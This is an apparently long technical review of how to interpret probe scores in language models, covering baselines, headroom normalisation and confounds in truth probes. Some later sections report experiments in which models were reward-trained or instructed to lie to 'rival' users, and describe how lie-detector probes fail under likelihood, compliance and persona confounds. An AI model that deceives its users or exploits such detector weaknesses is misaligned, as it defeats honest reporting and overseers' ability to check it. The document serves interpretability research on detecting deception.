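Both the plain difference and the conditional gain are in bits or points, and ten points can be nearly everything or very little. In *How High Is 0.6?* (October 2026), Pranjal Garg, an independent researcher, proposes reading every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a declared set of simple inputs allows, for example the word counts of a text. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's normalised score is the share of the headroom that it covers:

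U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 for a probe at the floor and 1 for a probe at the ceiling. The floor is a threshold for evidence, and a probe that does worse than the simple inputs falls below it and gets a negative U. No probe can truly exceed the ceiling, because a model's vectors are computed from its input.

If the words alone almost determine the label, the embedding-layer baseline will be close to the best achievable accuracy. The gap is also small when the text barely reveals the label, for example because the descriptions are ambiguous or the labels careless, since this lowers the best achievable accuracy. In both cases the probe score is weak evidence about what the model computes, however high or low it is.

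### Published probes against a text-only floor

Garg computed floors for four well-known results without using a language model. The inputs were counts of short character or word sequences, or summaries of game moves. For each floor, Garg tried linear and non-linear classifiers, chose one on validation data, and tested it on the published test set or an equivalent one. The ceiling for Othello is exactly 1. Garg also set it to 1 for the other results, where it can't be estimated from the text because predicting where a city lies, for example, takes knowledge from outside the training data.

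| What the probe predicts | Score | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| Coordinates of US places | R² | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | R² | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment titles | R² | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
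| Dates of news headlines | R² | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |
| Othello squares: black, white, empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello squares: mine, theirs, empty (linear probe) | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to Spanish translations | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 |
| A user's age | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| A user's education | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

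In cells with two numbers, the first is for a smaller Llama-2 model (7 billion parameters for places and dates, 13 billion for truth) and the second is for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The places and dates come from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. The spelling of a place name predicts its location surprisingly well, but at the scale of a country or the world the probes still cover between 63% and 77% of the headroom that spelling leaves. They don't within New York City, where names often include a borough or a number and the larger model's score of 0.36 lies inside the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. This is consistent with Gurnee and Tegmark's own test, in which their probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training. Raw scores need to be compared with a floor because the smaller model scores 0.79 on both historical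 figures and entertainment titles, yet its probe covers 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for entertainment titles.

In the board game Othello, players trap lines of their opponent's discs and flip them to their own colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer that receives only lists of moves, and probed it for the state of each square. Labelling each square by who placed the disc there, and ignoring flips, gets 80% of squares right, against 46% by chance. A linear probe for black, white and empty scores below 80%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as mine, theirs and empty, from the point of view of the player to move, and a linear probe on Garg's data reached 99%. So the model's vectors reflect the flips, in a form that depends on whose turn it is.

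On most of Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets, a classifier that uses only word and character sequences scores close to chance, and on two it scores 62% to 65%. On the two sets of number comparisons it scores 97% and 99%, probably because a statement that something is larger than a number in the nineties is nearly always false. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on those two sets is therefore almost no evidence that the middle layers add anything to the words. Accuracy on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on is better evidence. When Garg trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the word-and-character baseline scored 49% and the published probes scored 97%. Training on plain and negated city statements and testing on negated translations gave 50% for the baseline and 96% and 99% for the probes.

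The floor for transfer from plain to negated city statements was 35%, below chance, because the chosen classifier had memorised city and country pairs and the negated dataset repeats every pair with the label reversed. U is not meaningful with a below-chance floor, so Garg compares the raw scores instead, which were 75% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. Measured against the 35% floor, the larger model's inverted probe would appear to have had a small success.

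The user attributes come from Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), who trained probes on Llama-2-Chat to tell a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations while playing users with those attributes. Classifiers that used only word and character sequences were 92% to 98% accurate, and limiting them to the user's turns made almost no difference. A classifier trained on the GPT-3.5 conversations dropped to between 76% and 90% on the Llama-2-Chat ones, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's writing style. The published probes scored 94% to 98%, about as accurate as the classifiers that used only the text. The model may still represent its user, but these conversations can't test for that because they spell the attributes out.

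### Comparing datasets with different headroom

Garg also criticises the conditional gain, using small transformers with a known task. Each model pools the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. It receives every study's result and sampling variance, but has to infer how much the true effects vary between studies. The probe's target is the total precision of the studies, which depends on that variation, and the floor is how well the sampling variances alone predict that target.

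Garg then tested the models on data with much noisier studies. With linear probes throughout, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, because noisy results reveal less about the hidden quantity. The gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 both before and after the shift, so the models were still extracting about the same share of what was available, even though the drop in gain alone might suggest that their representations had become half as good.

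The criticism is correct, but it concerns comparisons between datasets. Along a single accuracy curve, every layer has the same texts, the same floor and the same ceiling. U is then the original curve with a new scale on its axis. It has the same peak and the same decline, and it does nothing about a layer that has dropped word identity. Conditional probing does change the shape of the curve, as the RoBERTa results show. The two corrections can be combined by putting the joined probe's score into the formula for U:

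U(conditional) = (score of [B; h(ℓ)] − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In theory this is never below the ordinary U, so the ordinary version can understate what a layer adds but not overstate it. For Othello, the two versions led to the same conclusions. Joining the layer to the record of disc placements added nothing for the labels black, white and empty, and 18 points for mine and theirs.

The numbers in Garg's re-analysis are less solid than the idea, because they are one author's work and most of the probe scores come straight from the original publications. Garg reran one of these probes, for New York City, and got 0.218 against the published 0.219. A ceiling of 1 makes U too low when the best possible score is below 1, while a floor from a weak classifier makes U too high, and nobody knows which error is larger in a given row. Estimating the ceiling doesn't remove the problem, since for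 the study-pooling task the model covers 78% of the headroom with the exact ceiling and 95% with one estimated by a linear classifier.

The choice of floor matters at least as much. A non-linear Othello probe covers 72% of the headroom above a floor that uses only the move number and the square, but 45% of the headroom above one that uses disc placement. Garg addresses this by reporting a series of increasingly rich floors, declared before looking at the probe scores. The embedding table may already mark "Paris" as a European city, which a classifier on letters has to learn from the training names. Comparing a probe with an n-gram floor therefore measures what the whole model adds to the text, while comparing it with a layer-0 floor measures what the layers add to the embeddings.

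### The emotion probe, worked through

The plain difference and U can both be calculated for Bollepally and colleagues' probe for ten emotions. The table compares the probe's 63.6% accuracy at layer 11 with each reference point, and the last column uses 100% as the ceiling.

| Reference point | Accuracy (%) | Layer 11 is higher by | U with this floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 | 53.6 points | 0.60 |
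| Shuffled training labels | 10.6 | 53.0 points | 0.59 |
| Mean-pooled embedding layer | 54.5 | 9.1 points | 0.20 |
| Weighted word counts | 54.6 | 9.0 points | 0.20 |

With 800 test items, the sampling error on the nine-point gain over the words is at most about five points either way, so U is roughly between 0.1 and 0.3. We could narrow that range if the study had reported how often the two classifiers were right on the same descriptions.

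The ceiling of 100% is too high. Bollepally and colleagues also trained classifiers on pairs of emotions. The probe scored 60.3% on "afraid" against "terrified", and word counts scored 61.4%. The probe scored 60.9% on "angry" against "furious". One description with the label "angry" reads "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball", and nothing in it rules out "furious". If 60% is about the best anyone could do on those two pairs, even a reader who made no other mistakes would reach 60% on four emotions and 100% on six, or 84% overall. The possible gain over word counts would fall from 45 points to 29, and U would rise to 0.31. Having a few people label the same descriptions would give a better estimate of the ceiling.

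The pairs also show that a larger gain in percentage points can cover a smaller share of the headroom. Between "lonely" and "furious", the probe raises accuracy from 92.7% to 98.8%, a gain of six points that covers 84% of the headroom left by the words. Between "devastated" and "sad", it raises accuracy from 66.7% to 75.5%, which is nearly nine points but only about a quarter of the headroom, so most of the errors remain.

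They did not train a probe on the embedding layer and layer 11 together, so the conditional gain is unknown. Apart from estimation error, it should be at least as large as the plain difference. If it were 15 points, some of the information in the embedding layer would have become hard to read by layer 11, and the middle layers would be adding more than the published curve shows.

### Which number supports which claim

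| Claim | Number to report | What has to stand beside it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe is a better detector than a text classifier | Plain difference from the strongest text-only classifier | Sampling error on the difference; the same test on a new source |
| Layer ℓ holds information about the label that the words don't give | Conditional gain over mean-pooled layer 0 | The two scores behind it; the check with another text's vector |
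| The feature fades, or persists, towards the last layer | Conditional gain at every layer | The plain curve, to show how much of the decline is word identity |
| A model represents the feature better in one dataset than in another | U, or its conditional version | Floor and ceiling for each dataset and how the researcher obtained them |
| A truth probe doesn't depend on wording | Transfer score beside the transfer floor | Raw scores instead of U if the floor is below chance |

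Accuracy is good enough for most of these comparisons, and readers understand it better than bits. V-information is worth the extra effort when accuracies are close to 100%, because a probe can become more certain of answers it already gets right, which accuracy doesn't measure.

When headroom is small, a few answers can change U substantially. If the words reach 97% and the probe 96%, with a ceiling of 100%, U is −0.33, and two more correct answers per hundred from the probe would raise it to +0.33. In such cases the researcher should report the two accuracies with their intervals and build a dataset in which the words predict less.

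## Middle-layer accuracy from a different computed property

In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier that sees only the wording scores close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's truth datasets. If a middle-layer probe scores 95% on those datasets, the model must have computed something beyond the wording, but it could be a different property that correlates with truth in the dataset.

If every true statement in a dataset is what a reader would expect and every false one is unexpected, the labels "true" and "expected" are identical. Probes trained on either label then have the same weights at every layer, so their accuracy curves are the same. Conditional probing and headroom can't separate the two properties, because they only correct for what the words reveal.

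A test can distinguish expectedness from truth only on texts where the two disagree. If a probe detects only expectedness, its accuracy on a test set is the share of texts where expectedness and truth agree. That share is 100% in the dataset above, 50% if the two are unrelated, and 0% on a conflict set, which contains only texts where they disagree.

### How likely the text is

A language model learns to predict text, so the probability of a statement is an obvious candidate. Marks and Tegmark measured how the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth. The last column below estimates how well a cut-off on log probability alone would classify the statements, assuming log probability is normally distributed with the same spread for true and false statements.

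| Dataset | Correlation with truth | Estimated accuracy of "likely means true" |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 95% |
| Spanish translations | 0.95 | Nearly 100% |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 21% |
| Negated Spanish translations | −0.89 | 3% |

The signs reverse because "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". High accuracy on negated statements is therefore evidence that a probe is not tracking likelihood, unlike high accuracy on plain statements.

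Marks and Tegmark also built a control dataset called "likely", with 10,000 pieces of non-factual text. Each ends in either the most likely final token under LLaMA-13B or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on this dataset did well on Spanish translations but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are anti-correlated. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent truth-relevant information beyond plausibility.

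The "likely" result shows that a likelihood direction differs from a truth direction, but it doesn't show which of the two a given truth probe has found. The near-perfect transfer from plain and negated city statements to negated translations, described in the previous section, is better evidence on that question, since a likelihood probe should score about 3% on those translations.

That evidence comes from a single layer of each model. The question is open at earlier layers, because Poulis and colleagues found that probes from layers 4 to 10 reverse on negated statements, as a likelihood probe would. Running the "likely" dataset through every layer would give a likelihood curve to plot beside the truth curve.

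### Familiar phrasing and recalled facts

A related possibility is that the model recognises true statements because they resemble sentences in its training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by rewriting statements in unusual forms that kept their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words to imitate Yoda's speech, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the label.

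They trained a new probe on each rewritten dataset. A low score therefore can't be due to a probe that fails to transfer. It means that the label itself has become harder to read from the model's vectors. As a measure of unfamiliarity they used perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text surprising:

perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token | earlier tokens))

Three methods of separating true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements before any rewriting. All three AUROCs fell as perplexity rose. AUROCs also fell on three question-answering benchmarks and in all four model families, though the size of the drop varied greatly among the families. Restricting one benchmark to questions that the model answered correctly barely changed the rate of decline.

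The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. For the same model, probe and benchmark (MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam), Haller and colleagues report a slope of −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. They call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation, which can't be below −1.

Two of the rewrites don't fit the pattern. Translation lowered the AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity, and negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the non-linear probe. The negation result agrees with earlier evidence that a probe trained on negated statements can classify them as true or false even when a probe trained on plain statements can't.

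A decline in probe accuracy under typos has at least two explanations. The original probes may have detected how familiar a statement was, and typos make true and false statements alike less familiar. Or the model may compute truth but fail to recognise the misspelled names it needs to do so. Haller and colleagues report only the best layer for each model and probe, so their results don't show at which depth the signal disappears. Plotting accuracy by layer at each level of typos would help distinguish the two explanations. If the signal disappears from early layers first while later layers remain accurate, the early part of the original curve probably came from familiarity.

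*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge. It distinguishes false outputs that have no basis in what the model has learned from those that come from a strong but misleading association, which involve internal processes much like those of correct recall. A probe that detects recall would flag the first kind as false and miss the second. Its accuracy on a dataset that mixes them would be intermediate, so each kind needs its own accuracy curve.

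### The answer that the context prescribes

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) clearly demonstrates two properties sharing one label. In a simple game, a system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) tells the model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1". A user claiming to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter consistently stands for 1.

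| | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit (truth) | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are always equal, so training a probe on these trials with truth labels gives the same probe as training it with prescribed-answer labels. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the positive examples for one label are the negative examples for the other. For any probe trained on ally trials, and with both scores measured on rival trials, it follows that

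AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reward, using three random seeds, until it lied to rivals on every evaluated trial. At the last layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on rival trials, which is equivalent to 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with truth as the label, scored 1.000 on the same vectors, so the low AUROC does not show that training taught the model to hide the truth.

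| Model | Lies to rivals | Ally-trained probe | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give rivals a constant answer, which is false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes did not reverse, so aliasing does not always lead to a reversal.

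In one seed of Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the ally-trained probe ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 on. The probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there, so the secret bit remained readable. In late layers, the ally-trained probe followed the answer the model was about to give instead.

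A researcher can't tell which kind of probe they have from high accuracy on ally trials. Jayabahu tested two truth probes on Llama-3.1-8B under the same system prompt, one trained under that prompt and the other under a different one. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

The probe trained on both roles had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers of examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input rather than something the model computed.

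A second version of the game tests for copying. Its prompt gives two quantities and a rule that sets the bit, for example to 1 if queue P holds fewer items than queue Q. In this version, the accuracy of a probe trained on both roles in Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The late rise is good evidence that the model computed the bit. However, none of the models lied reliably in this version, so it doesn't repeat the main experiment with an inferred fact.

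Outside such games, a probe can pick up the model's own judgement of an answer instead of the prescribed answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases where a model confidently misjudged an answer. Probe directions built from correctness labels often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The effect remained after controlling for answer likelihood and length.

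### A stress test of lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested several candidates on the same probes. They asked three models about 100 questions for each of 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Each question had one answer from the persona and one from the ordinary assistant. The final dataset has 8,916 responses.

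In this form the system prompt gives the label away, because every false answer follows a persona prompt. They therefore made a second version in which both answers follow the same persona prompt. They also built three conflict sets:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains worked examples with wrong answers, because a stated scoring rule rewards them. The model then finds the next wrong answer likelier than the right one.
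- **Persona belief.** The system prompt describes someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct reply, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Training data of the probe | Persona, own prompts | Persona, same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
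|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and negated facts, raw text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after "be honest" or "be untruthful" | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
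| Chat facts plus forced wrong answers (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes in the first two rows continue the approach of Marks and Tegmark and of Bürger and colleagues. Training on both plain and negated statements protected these probes from confounding by likelihood but not by compliance. Nearly all earlier probes fell below chance on compliance. The one exception, which is not in the table, gave reversed predictions on other tests.

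The new probe's training data include yes-or-no questions with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Both answers appear, labelled by whether they are factually right, so the true answer is unlikely and goes against the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounds. The 0.976 score on personas is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

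Their own results also show that the list of confounds is incomplete. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three conflict sets but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly cautions that its own truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

For each probe, they chose the earliest layer with the highest validation AUROC, which was a middle layer in most cases. For two probes this gave layers 4 and 5, so they used performance on a separate role-play dataset instead and got layers 22 and 36. One of the two had learned to separate instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest. A few early layers are probably enough to carry that difference in wording forward, and an accuracy curve that peaks there measures how well the probe detects the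 instruction rather than the lie.

### Why a truth feature might arise anyway

Models may still have a truth feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for one to develop and a mechanism that makes it linearly readable.

Their artificial training texts have four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices whether the first pair is correct can predict the second attribute better. One that ignores this has to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. It then pays −log₂ ρ extra bits on true texts and −log₂(1 − ρ) on false ones, an average of

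H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is 1 bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are. The formula assumes a very large number of possible attributes.

The mechanism needs one attention layer and a normalisation step, which rescales a vector by its length. When the model processes a subject, it adds the attribute it has stored for that subject and subtracts the subject itself. For the attribute, it does the reverse. If the two belong together, these contributions largely cancel, leaving a shorter vector.

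A linear probe can't measure a vector's length directly, but normalisation can make a difference in length linearly separable. Suppose true pairs give the vector (1, 0) and false pairs give (1, 2) or (1, −2). The true vector lies halfway between the false ones, so no linear probe can separate the classes. Dividing each vector by its length gives (1, 0), (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), and a cut-off on the first number then separates true pairs from false ones.

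Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models on such texts, with ρ = 0.99. Probes on the embedding layer and probes after attention but before normalisation did no better than always giving the majority answer. The models memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on natural-language facts went through the same two phases.

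The toy model therefore shows that prediction alone can produce a truth feature, even when no words mark texts as true or false. Its accuracy curve also starts at chance at layer 0 and rises in later layers, which researchers take as evidence of a truth feature.

It establishes much less about large models. Ravfogel and colleagues call it a proof of concept and think it unlikely that real models use the same mechanism. They tested only some consequences of their account in LLaMA-3-8B. For example, the correct attribute in a statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits their account, but a model that simply continues a pattern of wrong answers would do the same.

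Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in natural text is also indirect. In news articles labelled for whether each event certainly happened, they found that "certain-false" events occur together about twice as often as expected by chance. In this kind of labelling, "certain-false" normally means that the article presents the event as not having happened, and such denials could cluster even if false claims don't.

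The toy model also confounds truth with two other properties. "True" means the attribute that the training texts usually pair with a subject, so truth and common belief have the same label. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate these two either. Because the two pairs in a text are either both true or both false, "this pair is correct" also can't be distinguished from "this text is reliable".

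### Datasets that separate the candidates

Each conflict set in the table below reverses or removes the link between truth and one candidate property. For every candidate except familiar phrasing, the researcher plots a transfer curve by testing the existing probes on the conflict set. Familiar phrasing requires training a new probe at each layer.

| Candidate | Test data | Curve if the probe reads the candidate | Curve if it reads truth |
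|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Negated translations, or worked examples that make the wrong answer likely | Falls towards 0 as the original curve rises | Rises towards 1 |
| Familiar phrasing | True and false statements, all in unusual wording | Stays near 0.5 | Rises, perhaps some layers later |
| Recall of an association | Correct answers against errors from strong associations | Stays near 0.5 | Rises |
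| The model's own judgement | Correct answers it rejects and wrong ones it endorses | Falls towards 0 | Rises |
| Prescribed answer | Contexts that call for a false answer | Falls below 0.5, possibly only in late layers | Stays high to the last layer |
| Persona's belief | A persona with a false belief it need not state | Falls towards 0 | Rises |
| Compliance | Correct answers that break an instruction | Falls towards 0 | Rises |
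| Reliability of the text | True statements after false ones, and the reverse | Falls towards 0 | Rises |
| Common belief | Popular misconceptions and their corrections | Falls towards 0 | Rises |

The last row is the hardest to interpret because the model may have learned the misconception. A low score could then mean that the probe tracks what the model represents as true. Researchers can limit this problem by keeping only items the model answers correctly when asked directly, as von Klinski and colleagues did for their personas.

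A probe can also switch from tracking one property to another with depth, as the Gemma-2-9B curves show, so a good conflict score at the peak layer doesn't establish which property the probe tracks at other layers. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires intervening on the activations.

Existing data may contain too few texts on which the labels disagree for such a test. If two labels agree on a share p of the texts, a researcher who needs n disagreements has to collect about n / (1 − p) texts. Jayabahu uses 25 disagreements as the minimum, which takes 100 texts if the labels agree on 75% of them, 500 at 95% and 2,500 at 99%, and the test is impossible if the labels always agree.

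Even 25 conflicts are enough for a rough answer. With 12 texts in one class and 13 in the other, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so only scores below about 0.27 or above 0.73 are clearly different from chance. With 100 texts in each class, those limits narrow to about 0.42 and 0.58. Finding 200 conflicts among texts whose labels agree 95% of the time takes about 4,000 texts, so it is usually easier to write conflicting texts deliberately.
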